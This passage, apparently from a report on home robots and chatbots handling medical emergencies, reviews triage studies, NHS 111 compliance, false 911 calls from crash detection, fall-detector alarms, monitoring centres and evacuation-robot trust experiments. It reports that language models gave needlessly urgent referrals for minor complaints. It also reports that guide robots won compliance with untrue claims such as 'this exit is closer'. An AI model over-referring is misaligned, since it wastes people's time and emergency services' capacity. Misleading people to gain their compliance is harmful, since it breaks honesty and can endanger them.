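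The way people describe a problem may also affect how urgent a model judges it to be. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, models underestimated the urgency of serious cases in 10 of 24 replies to prompts written for a patient, but in 3 of 24 replies to prompts written for a specialist. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because a home robot will mostly hear from patients.

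### What people decide after asking a chatbot

Even if a model can choose the right level of care, the person asking may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what they would do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, chosen at random, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

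The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average when researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without a model did. Both groups of people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The transcripts show where the advantage was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person left important information out of their opening message. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended part of an American telephone number and then Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, though everyone in the study lived in Britain. A referral is of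 little use without the local number, and a robot's maker can easily prevent this mistake by storing it.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. Current ones would probably score higher on their own, but that might not help much if people still leave out important symptoms. A robot in the room might see that someone is pale or breathing fast without being told. Nobody in this study was ill, and real pain might make people describe their symptoms more fully or less coherently.

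Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, avoided the problem of missing information by entering the symptoms themselves and showing people the result. Their 600 participants in Germany chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care before and after seeing the advice. Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, raised the share of right choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

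ChatGPT changed some people's minds, mostly towards more urgent care. After seeing its advice, 13% of people chose a more urgent option and 4% a less urgent one. In the emergency cases, the share who chose emergency care rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, though so few people had these cases that chance could explain the rise. The share who correctly chose self-care fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. In interviews, some people said they would see a doctor quickly because the advice contradicted what they had thought or gave them too many possibilities to weigh.

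### How many people go when told to go

Both studies recorded what people said they would do. The best evidence on what people do comes from telephone advice lines, particularly NHS 111. People in England ring it when they need medical help but don't think the problem is life-threatening. Staff without clinical training answer most of the calls and follow a computerised set of questions.

Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. Of the 241,174 callers told to go to an emergency department, 68.6% went within 48 hours, and nearly all of those went within four hours. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, found a figure of 42% in London. Much of the difference arises because the London team looked only at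 the next service each caller used, so someone who saw an out-of-hours doctor first did not count as following the advice. About 34% of the London callers told to go to an emergency department have no further contact on record, close to the 31% in Yorkshire who didn't attend.

The London figures are less certain because the advice was missing from two-thirds of the records. But Nakubulwa and colleagues cite other research with similar results, including a pooled estimate of 62% for following telephone advice in general and 68.6% for Australians told to go to an emergency department immediately. They also cite evidence that people follow advice more often when it matches what they expected. A resident who has decided that the alarm needs a new battery is therefore among those least likely to act on a referral.

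People might be less likely to follow a robot's advice than advice given over the telephone. Those who ring NHS 111 have already decided to seek advice from a health service, and they speak to a person. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. It adds that this research rests largely on stated intentions, so there is no figure for chatbots, let alone robots, comparable to the 68.6% in Yorkshire.

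### When a missed referral is worse than no robot

Some people would seek help without being told, so a robot deserves credit only for the extra people who do. It may also put some people off if it misses the emergency and reassures them. Suppose that half of all people with a certain emergency would seek help on their own. If the robot refers them, 70% do. If it tells them they can wait, only 20% do. Let *r* be the share of emergencies that the robot recognises. The share of people who seek help is then

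0.7 × *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*) = 0.2 + 0.5 × *r*.

The share of people who seek help exceeds the original 50% only if *r*, the share of emergencies the robot recognises, is above 60%. A robot that recognises 90% of emergencies raises the share who seek help to 65%, but one that recognises 48%, as ChatGPT Health did in its four hardest cases, lowers it to 44%.

The 20% is a guess, but wrong answers did harm in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so some such effect is likely. A robot that isn't sure whether something is an emergency can avoid this harm by not reassuring anyone. If it misses an emergency but says nothing about the urgency, half of those people still seek help, and any referral it makes is a gain.

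### What a dispatcher can add

A referral's usefulness also depends on whether there is someone to call who can help. The tranquilliser patient in Gringras's benchmark had nobody to call, but when a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, the fire service can bring a meter and measure the gas.

The value of human help is best documented for cardiac arrest. According to the American Red Cross' *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR*, the dispatchers who answer emergency calls learn to recognise a cardiac arrest from the caller's description and to help the caller give CPR. Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*, reviewed 14 studies of this coaching, covering 661,059 cardiac arrests. They looked at how many patients survived with enough brain function to live independently, and the median results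 were:

| | No CPR from a bystander | CPR coached by a dispatcher | CPR started without coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| On leaving hospital (4 studies) | 4.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| After one month (3 studies) | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Patients did better with coached CPR than with no CPR. They did better still when a bystander started CPR without being prompted, probably in part because those bystanders began sooner and more of them had training.

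All 14 studies were observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a caller may be less willing to attempt CPR on someone who has clearly been dead for some time, which would make coaching look more effective than it is. Some studies adjusted for such differences as far as they could. In a large Korean study, coached CPR was associated with 1.6 times the odds of surviving with good brain function in cities, and 3.5 times the odds in rural areas, compared with no CPR.

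The coached group also includes only callers who gave CPR. In the five studies that reported it, a median of 70% of dispatchers' coaching attempts led to CPR. If coaching accounts for the entire difference of 2.6 percentage points at hospital discharge, 1,000 attempts would lead to about 18 more survivors in good condition (0.7 × 2.6% × 1,000).

The studies compared dispatcher coaching to no CPR at all, so they don't show that a dispatcher coaches better than a robot could. But a dispatcher can send an ambulance, so the caller needs a dispatcher either way.

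A referral to emergency services helps less the later it comes. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that each extra 30 seconds before anyone recognised the cardiac arrest was associated with a 3% decrease in good recovery, and that dispatchers who asked fewer questions got callers to start chest compressions sooner. A robot that interviews a bystander before making a referral adds the same kind of delay. When someone has collapsed, it should tell the bystander to call first and leave most of the questions to the dispatcher.

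### Needless referrals

A maker could avoid missing emergencies by having the robot refer everyone. Language models already tend to refer people with ordinary complaints too readily. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' mistakes were advice that was too urgent. With a standard prompt, the models always recognised the two emergencies in the test but gave the right advice in only 13.4% of the cases that people could have treated at home. A prompt based on how experienced people recognise familiar situations raised this to 29.8%, but the models then missed the emergencies 2% of the time. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 64.8% of its responses to minor complaints, though it mostly suggested a routine appointment and never sent anyone to an emergency department.

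Human advisers also send people to hospital unnecessarily. In Yorkshire, 16.5% of the callers who went to an emergency department on NHS 111's advice did not need anything that only such a department could provide. The service also made the opposite mistake. Of the 289,748 callers who went to an emergency department after being told to look after themselves or see someone such as a family doctor, 36.7% were admitted to hospital. Some of them may have got worse after the call, but many were evidently right to go against the advice. A system tuned to reduce needless visits could easily produce more such cases.

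It isn't clear how much chatbots add to the load on health services. Participants in Kopka and colleagues' study became more inclined to seek urgent care after seeing ChatGPT's advice, while Bean and colleagues found no significant increase. Even a small shift could matter if tens of millions of people ask chatbots for medical advice.

A high rate of false alarms could also make referrals less effective. Suppose people tell a robot about 1,000 health worries, of which 10 are emergencies, and it refers 90% of the emergencies and 10% of the rest. Only 9 of its 108 referrals (8%) will be for emergencies. People who have made several pointless trips to hospital may stop going. If the share who follow a referral falls from 70% to 50%, only 4.5 of the 10 people in danger will seek help because of the robot. If a stricter robot refers only 8 of the emergencies but 70% of people still follow its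 referrals, 5.6 of the 10 will seek help because of it.

Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms suggests that this could happen, but none of these triage studies followed the same people through repeated referrals, so the size of the drop is unknown. A maker shouldn't use the possibility as an excuse for missing emergencies, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a wasted morning.

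The better remedy is to offer more than one level of referral. A robot in England could send people to the emergency number, to NHS 111 or to a family doctor the next day, and reserve the emergency number for a short list of signs such as a collapse or difficulty breathing. A sounding carbon monoxide alarm belongs on that list. Even if 80% of alarms are false, 20% of the calls would come from a house with carbon monoxide in it, compared with 8% of the referrals in the example above.

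## Robots that contact a human themselves

A referral fails if the person never makes contact, and about three in ten callers whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did not go. A robot with a telephone connection could avoid this by making the call itself. But people usually consider whether anything is really wrong before they call, and without that check the robot's false alarms go straight to whoever answers.

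In robot-initiated contact, the robot starts the call because it has detected something, such as a fall, a sounding alarm or a question that nobody answers. If a resident says "call my daughter" and the robot dials, the resident has made the decision and the robot is working as a voice-activated telephone.

The call can go to emergency services, to a relative or carer, or to a remote operator who works for the robot's maker. The nearest examples already on sale are the crash detection on Apple's phones, a companion robot called ElliQ, and NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X:

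| | Emergency services (iPhone) | Relative or carer (ElliQ) | Remote operator (NEO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensors detect a jolt like a severe car crash | The user asks for help, or feels unwell or in pain | The owner books help with a chore |
| Chance to stop it | A 20-second alarm before the call | Health updates need the user's consent | Access needs permission, and the household can override it |
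| What the human receives | A recorded message and a location | A notification | A view through the robot's cameras |
| Who decides what happens next | The dispatcher | The relative | The operator and the household |

Only the phone calls emergency services.

### What home robots do now

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot for people over 60 who spend most of the day alone. It can notify a chosen contact when the user asks for help, but Intuition Robotics' help page says it is "currently not an emergency device". The company's *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) state that owners cannot use it to reach 911, the American emergency number, and should keep another phone for that purpose. ElliQ also needs mains power and WiFi, and after a power cut someone has to press its power button before it fully works again. A storm could therefore injure someone and cut off the robot's connection at the same time.

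The reviewer in The Senior List's *ElliQ Review* found it "baffling" that a companion for older people came without an emergency response service. Other buyers may assume it has one. The company's position is defensible, since a robot that depends on WiFi is a poor substitute for an alarm button. However, a contract is a bad place to state a limitation when knowing about it might save someone's life, and ElliQ could easily say it aloud during set-up.

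Human operators can help the NEO home robot with housework. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced NEO in *NEO Home Robot* at $20,000, with deliveries from 2026. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. These operators wear virtual-reality headsets and work at times the user has chosen, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Computerra reported that NEO was on sale but still worked under an operator's control.

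Neither the announcement nor 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describes any role for NEO in an emergency. NEO has cameras, speakers and a 5G connection, which is most of the hardware it would need to call for help. But its remote operators are booked in advance, so one may not be available when a resident collapses.

With no home robot to study, the best evidence comes from phones, fall detectors and alarm buttons.

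### False calls from the ski slopes

Apple introduced crash detection with the iPhone 14 in September 2022. The Colorado Sun reported that Apple's engineers developed it with data from crash laboratories, real crashes and ordinary driving. If the phone detects what seems to be a severe crash, it sounds an alarm and gives the owner 20 seconds to cancel. If the owner doesn't cancel, the phone calls 911 and repeats a recorded message every five seconds.

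Skiers also stop suddenly, and they keep their phones under thick clothing. During the first winter, The Colorado Sun, Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* and Digital Trends reported these counts, some of which include calls from Apple Watches:

| Place | Period | Automatic calls | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
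| Summit County, Colorado | One weekend in December | 71, none an emergency | The Colorado Sun |
| Summit County, Colorado | November, December, January | 111, 338 and 524 | Eastman |
| Grand County, Colorado | Each day | 20–30 | The Colorado Sun |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | Each day | 15–20 | The Colorado Sun |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From 1 December | 155, all false | FOX 29 |
| Nagano, Japan | 16 December to 23 January | 134 false calls, mainly from crash detection | Digital Trends |
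| Gifu, Japan | 1 to 23 January | 135, all false | Digital Trends |

Each call took up staff time. In Summit County, dispatchers called the phone back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. Cook County has one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after the jail's inmates. Its sheriff estimated that the 155 calls took nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about 12 minutes each.

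The calls also changed how dispatchers treated the alarm. Trina Dummer, who ran Summit County's 911 centre, told Eastman that the calls were "desensitizing us a little bit". Dispatchers in Grand County often screened the calls and did not ring back unless they had some other sign of trouble. Screening saves time, but the feature is meant for people too badly hurt to give any other sign.

Crash detection did work in the setting Apple designed it for. Two iPhones called Vail's dispatchers at the same moment, and both owners had been in a car crash. On the slopes, a dispatch supervisor in Utah told KPCW (2022), most alerts were not major crashes, but in serious cases they let the centre send the ski patrol to an injured person. A robot's alarm can likewise perform well in testing and badly in a place the testers left out. For example, a fall detector that works in a quiet demonstration flat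 may struggle in a home where grandchildren jump off the sofa.

MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023) lists Apple's software updates in November, February and March, and notes that Apple gave no details of the March one. Summit County's sheriff said an early update had not changed the number of calls. Monthly call totals rose after November, though the slopes were probably getting busier too. FOX 29 reported that Apple sent a team to Colorado and that the phone now waited ten seconds before starting a ten-second countdown with loud whoops. None of these reports has counts from after the March update, so they don't show whether the problem went away.

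### Fall detectors and alarm buttons

A home robot may watch for falls. Engineers usually develop fall detectors with volunteers who fall on purpose, and the devices do much worse with real falls. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, published in 2012, found that methods for wearable sensors detected 57% of real falls on average, and the best detected 83%. For most of the methods, about one alarm in five was a real fall.

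Newer methods detect more falls but still raise many false alarms. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020), the most promising method detected over 80% of real falls and gave a false alarm about once every two hours, a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in practice. They also show that a high percentage can be misleading, since one method correctly dismissed 95.5% of ordinary movements but still gave more than five false alarms an hour. A detector that makes 120 checks an hour and gets 4.5% of them wrong will raise 5.4 false alarms an hour.

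A small trial in a care home had better results. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine residents wore sensors for a total of 214 hours. The system detected the only fall and gave 10 false alarms, about one per day of monitoring. One fall is far too few to estimate what share of falls the system would miss.

People also raise false alarms themselves. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* followed 216 older people in the Czech Republic who used telecare, a service in which staff at a monitoring centre answer alarms from clients. Of 4,409 alarms, clients triggered 93% by pressing a button, and the devices triggered the rest when they detected a possible fall. The outcomes were:

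| Outcome | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The centre had to intervene | 732 | 16.6% |
| Accidental | 2,438 | 55.3% |
| Test | 508 | 11.5% |
| Other | 731 | 16.6% |

Five in six alarms therefore needed no intervention, although a person had pressed the button for nearly all of them. Critics should compare a robot's false alarms with this record instead of expecting none.

Research leaves it largely unclear whether fall detectors improve health. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reviewed trials in hospitals and care homes and found no good evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. But a detector that raises the alarm after a fall can hardly prevent that fall. Its main benefit should be reducing the time people spend on the floor, which counts of falls and injuries do not measure.

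### Ten false calls for each real one

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because emergencies are rare. Suppose a robot monitors a home for 1,000 days, during which there is one real emergency. It detects 95% of emergencies and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary day. On average it makes

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real calls, and
- 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false calls.

That is about 10.5 false calls for each real one. The robot's precision, which *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* defines as the proportion of alarms that are true, is 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99), or about 9%. Reducing false alarms improves the ratio far more than detecting every emergency would:

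| | Real calls | False calls | False calls for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 9.99 | 10.5 |
| Detects every emergency | 1.00 | 9.99 | 10.0 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% a day | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

A false-alarm rate of 1% a day is already hard to achieve. The care-home system, with about one false alarm a day, would raise more than 1,000 in the same period. If a maker advertises a 1% false-alarm rate but means 1% an hour rather than 1% a day, the household will have at least one false alarm on 21% of days.

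At Cook County's 12 minutes each, the 10.5 false calls for every real one take up about two hours of staff time, which may still be worthwhile if the real call saves a life. But if 100,000 homes had such a robot, emergency services would receive about 1,000 false calls a day and spend 200 hours a day on them. As in Colorado, dispatchers might then begin to discount any call from a robot.

Households may also lose patience with false calls. At these rates, a home would get three or four a year and have a real emergency less than once in two years. Livermore Fire, a fire service in Colorado, suggests that phone owners consider turning crash detection off for activities such as extreme sports, but anyone who forgets to turn it back on will drive home without it.

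Choosing the right trigger can help more than using a more sophisticated detector. If eight in ten carbon monoxide alarms are false, as assumed earlier, a robot that calls someone whenever the alarm sounds makes four false calls for each real one. Conformal prediction could set the threshold for a less obvious trigger, but it limits missed emergencies rather than false calls.

### Asking the resident first

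A confirmation prompt lets the resident stop a false call. The robot might say, "I think you've fallen. I'll call for help in 20 seconds unless you tell me not to." Suppose residents cancel 80% of false alarms, but also 5% of real ones because they are embarrassed or confused. The robot then makes about 2 false calls and 0.9 real ones in 1,000 days, so the ratio of false to real calls falls from 10.5 to 2.2.

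That improvement depends on residents hearing the prompt. A skier quoted by Eye on Sun Valley was concentrating so hard that she missed her phone's alarm and the sheriff's calls. The phone had also messaged her next of kin, and her family were planning a rescue by the time they reached her. At home, a resident might be in the shower or have taken out their hearing aids. The robot can't cancel the alert just because nobody answers, since the resident may be unconscious.

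Unlike a phone in a pocket, a robot can come closer, look at the person and ask again more loudly. Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, told FOX 29 that he would like phones to cancel the call if they detect that the owner is moving again. A robot with a camera could detect movement more reliably. However, people can move about after a stroke or during carbon monoxide poisoning, so movement is a better reason to ask another question than to cancel the call.

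A confirmation prompt also delays the call. Twenty seconds matters little after a simple fall but is a serious delay in a cardiac arrest. When a gas alarm sounds, the robot needs no confirmation. It can tell the resident to go outside, then call for help while they leave.

### Routing calls through a monitoring centre

The other common way to filter out false calls is to send calls to a monitoring centre first, as telecare services do. An operator speaks to the resident through the robot, looks through its camera if the resident has agreed, and rings emergency services if necessary. In the Czech figures, the centre handled all the accidental alarms and tests that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

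If the maker runs the centre, this arrangement also makes it pay for handling its devices' false calls. April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association told FOX 29 that owners are accountable for what their devices do. That is reasonable when an owner ignores a loud alarm, but an owner can't retrain a fall detector. If false calls go to public dispatchers, the company that could reduce them has little financial reason to do so.

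The weakness is that a centre can become a bottleneck. Suppose it receives 100 alarms a day, about as many as 9,000 robots would send at the rates above, and each takes 12 minutes on average. A single operator position, staffed day and night, would be busy for 20 hours out of 24. This sounds manageable, but alarms arrive at random and queue up behind one another. If call lengths vary widely, the standard formula for the average wait is

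call length × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 12 × (5/6) / (1/6) = 60 minutes.

With two operators on duty, the average wait falls to about two and a half minutes. To be safe, a centre therefore needs a lot of idle staff time, which a company under pressure to cut costs may not want to pay for. Buyers should ask how long operators take to respond. 1X's announcement of NEO does not include this figure.

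An operator can confirm only what the robot's sensors can show. The camera can show whether someone is lying on the kitchen floor, but it can't show whether there is carbon monoxide in the air when an alarm sounds. Asking an operator about the alarm would add delay, and the operator might say that it's probably the battery. A robot should therefore report a suspected fall to the centre and a gas alarm directly to the fire service, whose crews carry meters.

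### Consent to being watched and reported

A robot that can show an operator an emergency in the home can also show them the bedroom at other times. 1X has limited operators' access to its robot NEO. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that operators take control only upon request. YugaTech adds that the lights on NEO's ears change colour when they do, and GeneOnline reports that household members can monitor or override a session. Owners can also keep the robot out of some rooms, and it may be able to blur people in the operator's view.

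These protections against unwanted watching are sensible, but they would get in the way during an emergency, because an unconscious person can't give permission and an operator can't assess someone who appears as a blur. The rooms owners are most likely to close off include the bathroom, where the hard, wet floor makes falls dangerous. According to Road to VR, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, treats privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner gives up. That trade-off is real in an emergency, but a maker could also use it to justify constant access.

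The solution is to ask for consent beforehand and limit it to a narrow trigger. On the first day, a resident could agree that the camera will open to the monitoring centre only if the robot detects a fall and gets no answer for 30 seconds. The robot would announce the connection and keep a record of it. Some objections remain. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes buyers' worries about police access, and 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share information with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, for instance to comply with a lawful request. If the monitoring centre stores no footage of false alarms, it has less to hand over to the police.

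Some residents will not want the robot to tell anyone that they have fallen or feel ill. A man who has slipped and got up again may fear that his children will move him into a care home if they find out. Intuition Robotics lets ElliQ report pain or illness to a relative only with the user's explicit consent. Besides the moral reason for requiring consent, there is a practical one. Someone who expects the robot to report every complaint to their daughter may stop telling it when they feel ill.

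If an adult is awake, answers sensibly and says no, the robot should generally not call. A carbon monoxide alarm is a reasonable exception. The gas can cause confusion, which makes a refusal less reliable, and it may also endanger other people in the building. The robot should explain this exception at set-up.

### Relying on someone out of sight

When a robot contacts a human itself, the user's overtrust can shift from the robot to that human. A resident who knows that NEO has human operators may assume that one of them is watching, or that an operator who is good at folding laundry can also judge a head injury. Someone who asks ElliQ for help may wait for it to arrive, although ElliQ has notified only a son whose phone is switched off.

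Relying on the robot to call for help can cancel out the benefit of its calls. Suppose that 100 people fall and 60 of them could get help by themselves, and that the robot detects 57% of falls, the average in the 2012 tests. If those 60 still call, the robot helps 57% of the other 40, and about 83 people get help. If everyone leaves the call to the robot, only 57 people get help, fewer than the 60 who would without a robot. With 95% detection, 98 people get help if those who can call still do, and 95 if everyone relies on the robot, so relying on it does much less harm when it rarely misses a fall.

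The robot can discourage this by reporting what has happened. A resident who hears "I've contacted someone" may wait, so it is more useful to say "I rang your son and he didn't answer, so I'm calling 911" or "I can't get a connection. Use your phone." A robot that makes calls should keep going down a list until a person answers, then put that person on loudspeaker so that a dispatcher can coach a bystander whose hands are busy with CPR.

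## Whether results from screens hold for a speaking robot under time pressure

Until a dispatcher or relative answers, the resident has only the robot's voice for guidance. Most of the experiments on hedges, limitation statements and refusals used text, which people could read at their own speed and reread. None of them compared a warning on a screen with the same warning spoken by a robot during an emergency. Whether their results apply to a speaking robot under time pressure therefore has to be inferred, mostly from research on evacuations, voices and robots that make mistakes.

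### What changes when a robot speaks its advice

People can't reread a robot's spoken hedge, and it comes with no links, so it will probably protect them less than the hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. Those hedges seem to have helped largely by prompting people to look for information elsewhere.

Noise may also distort a warning. A household alarm has to be loud enough to wake people, so a resident may hear only part of what the robot says. They could hear "I can't tell whether the air is safe" as "the air is safe", or "I'm not sure, but it may be the battery" as "the battery". No fragment of "Go outside now" is likely to make them go back to bed. Makers could test each emergency sentence by deleting words and checking whether what remains is dangerous. This is also an inference, because none of the experiments described here measured how well people understand a robot over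 an alarm.

People are probably more likely to notice a robot's uncertainty if it speaks than if it shows a message on a screen. Many viewers of the Dutch firefighting video overlooked the reliability information on their screens. The Georgia Tech volunteers mostly watched the robot and missed the exit sign. Someone already watching a robot is likely to notice when it says "I don't know", provided they can hear it.

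### One mistake in a game and one in a corridor

Robinette and colleagues, who ran the Georgia Tech experiment, also tested faulty robots in two online game experiments, with very different results. People chose whether to use a robot guide in a virtual maze, went through the maze, and then chose again for a second one. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long way round or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one experiment, players could earn a dollar for getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit in time.

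In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner used a game set in a virtual office. A robot led each player to a meeting room, either directly or with a pointless detour. The game then announced a fire alarm and gave the player 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to one exit and a sign pointed to another.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, set such results beside those from the real corridor. The share of people who used or followed the robot was:

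| Setting | After good guidance | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, for money | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Virtual maze, for survival | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Real corridor | 13 of 13 | 27 of 29 |

The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time. The 27 people in the corridor come from every version of the experiment with a faulty robot, and some of them stood beside the robot instead of following it. Even so, the gap is large. After one mistake, about half of the players in the survival maze and three-quarters of those in the office did without the robot, while almost nobody in the corridor did.

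### Why people in the corridor kept following

Higher stakes are an unlikely explanation. When the maze became a matter of survival, the share of players who chose the robot at the start fell from 85% to 70%, and some wrote they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Imagined danger apparently made people warier of the robot, although the two experiments also used different robots. In the corridor, several volunteers said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. They may have followed the robot because they thought doing so carried little risk.

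The evidence on whether a robot's physical presence matters is mixed. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so by video. However, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality and found very similar exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot. In both versions, a fire alarm sounded while people were reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit. Holbrook and colleagues' drone operators also deferred to a projected robot as readily as to one in the room. People may be more likely to comply with an odd request when the robot is physically present, but they can follow a simulated guide just as readily when the rest of the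 situation is the same.

Stress is harder to rule out as a reason the volunteers followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious route, the one the robot was pointing to. But people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

The lack of an obvious alternative to the robot is the explanation that best fits the results. The maze game asked players whether they wanted the robot. In the virtual office, the instructions said players could take any path, and the exit sign was in plain view. Of the 149 people in that experiment who did not follow the robot, 126 went to the nearby marked exit. In the corridor, nobody offered the volunteers a choice, and Wagner and colleagues accept that many may not have realised they had one.

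This explanation is still an inference, because none of these experiments varied only the visibility of the alternative. If it is right, a hedge or refusal that works on a screen will work less well in a corridor unless the robot also points out another way to go. For example, the robot could follow "I may be wrong about this exit" with "The door you came in by is behind you", so that people who doubt its directions know where else to go.

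### Apologies that bring people back to a faulty robot

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a mistake. In the virtual office, the robot that had taken a detour tried this with short messages in speech bubbles. It apologised or promised to be a better guide, either when it reached the meeting room or after the emergency began. Another version told people during the emergency, "This exit is closer."

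Apologies and promises made straight after the mistake did not significantly increase the number of people who followed the robot. All three messages given during the emergency did, raising it to about the same level as for a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the words mattered. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about a "next time" that may never come. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the early and late apologies could have been due to chance.

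The robot's guidance was no more reliable after the apology than before it, and the exit it called closer was about as far away as the other one. People accepted the claim without checking it. An apology from a robot that still has the fault therefore increases overtrust instead of reducing it.

Timing may matter for limitation statements too. A notice given on the day of set-up comes even longer before the decision than an apology in the meeting room, so it seems likely to have little effect by the time an alarm sounds, which is another reason to repeat it then. But the messages tested all encouraged people to follow the robot, and nobody has shown that a message of doubt at the same moment would work as well to stop them.

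Many players also failed to take in the robot's message, even though it was in writing and no real alarm was sounding. Of 450 people, 29% could not identify the message afterwards, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Some groups had seen no message, so the share was probably higher among those who had seen one.

Apologies can also restore some trust in a physical robot. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched or counted foam bricks. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, and their view of its competence recovered only partly.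 No one was in danger, so the result doesn't show that people would follow such a robot in an emergency, such as a building fire.

### Explanations and the pull of a crowd

Words can also draw people towards a robot when everyone else is going the other way. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a virtual office in which the robot first led people in a figure of eight around some cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd of computer-controlled characters ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another. Each group of about 60 people saw a different message:

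| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asked people to follow it | 22% |
| Asked, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Asked, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Asked, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages raised the figure significantly above the figure from an earlier experiment with a silent robot. The increase with the uninformative reason "because I am a robot" could have been due to chance. The most effective message was again untrue, because both exits were equally far away.

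A short reason can outweigh both a recent mistake and the influence of a crowd, so a hedge beside it might have little effect. Someone who hears "I'm not certain, but I know the closest exit" may remember only the exit. This is an inference, because none of the messages contained a hedge. It applies to both text and speech, but a reader can go back and reread the hedge.

In a second experiment, the robot used 64 words to say that there was an emergency elsewhere in the building, that it knew all the exits and that its camera could find the nearest clear one. This message persuaded no more people than a 14-word version, and people who heard it took 7.47 seconds longer to get out. Nayyar and colleagues note that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation for a similar reason.

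The delay would probably be worse with speech. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a robot needs 26 seconds to say 64 words and 6 seconds to say 14. A hedge that explains what the robot knows, what it doesn't know and why may be useful on a screen, where people can skim it, but spoken in an emergency it would delay the instruction. The robot could instead say, "Go outside now and call emergency services. I don't know what set it off." That is 14 words, and it puts the instruction first in case the resident hears nothing else.

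### Natural voices

A more natural voice may make people more likely to follow a robot's bad advice. In *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025), 68 people played the guessing game Battleship with advice from a robot that had either a natural or a mechanical voice. The robot repeatedly gave wrong advice, and people were more likely to rely on it when its voice was natural. They also perceived the robot with the natural voice as safer, although the voice had no direct effect on trust.

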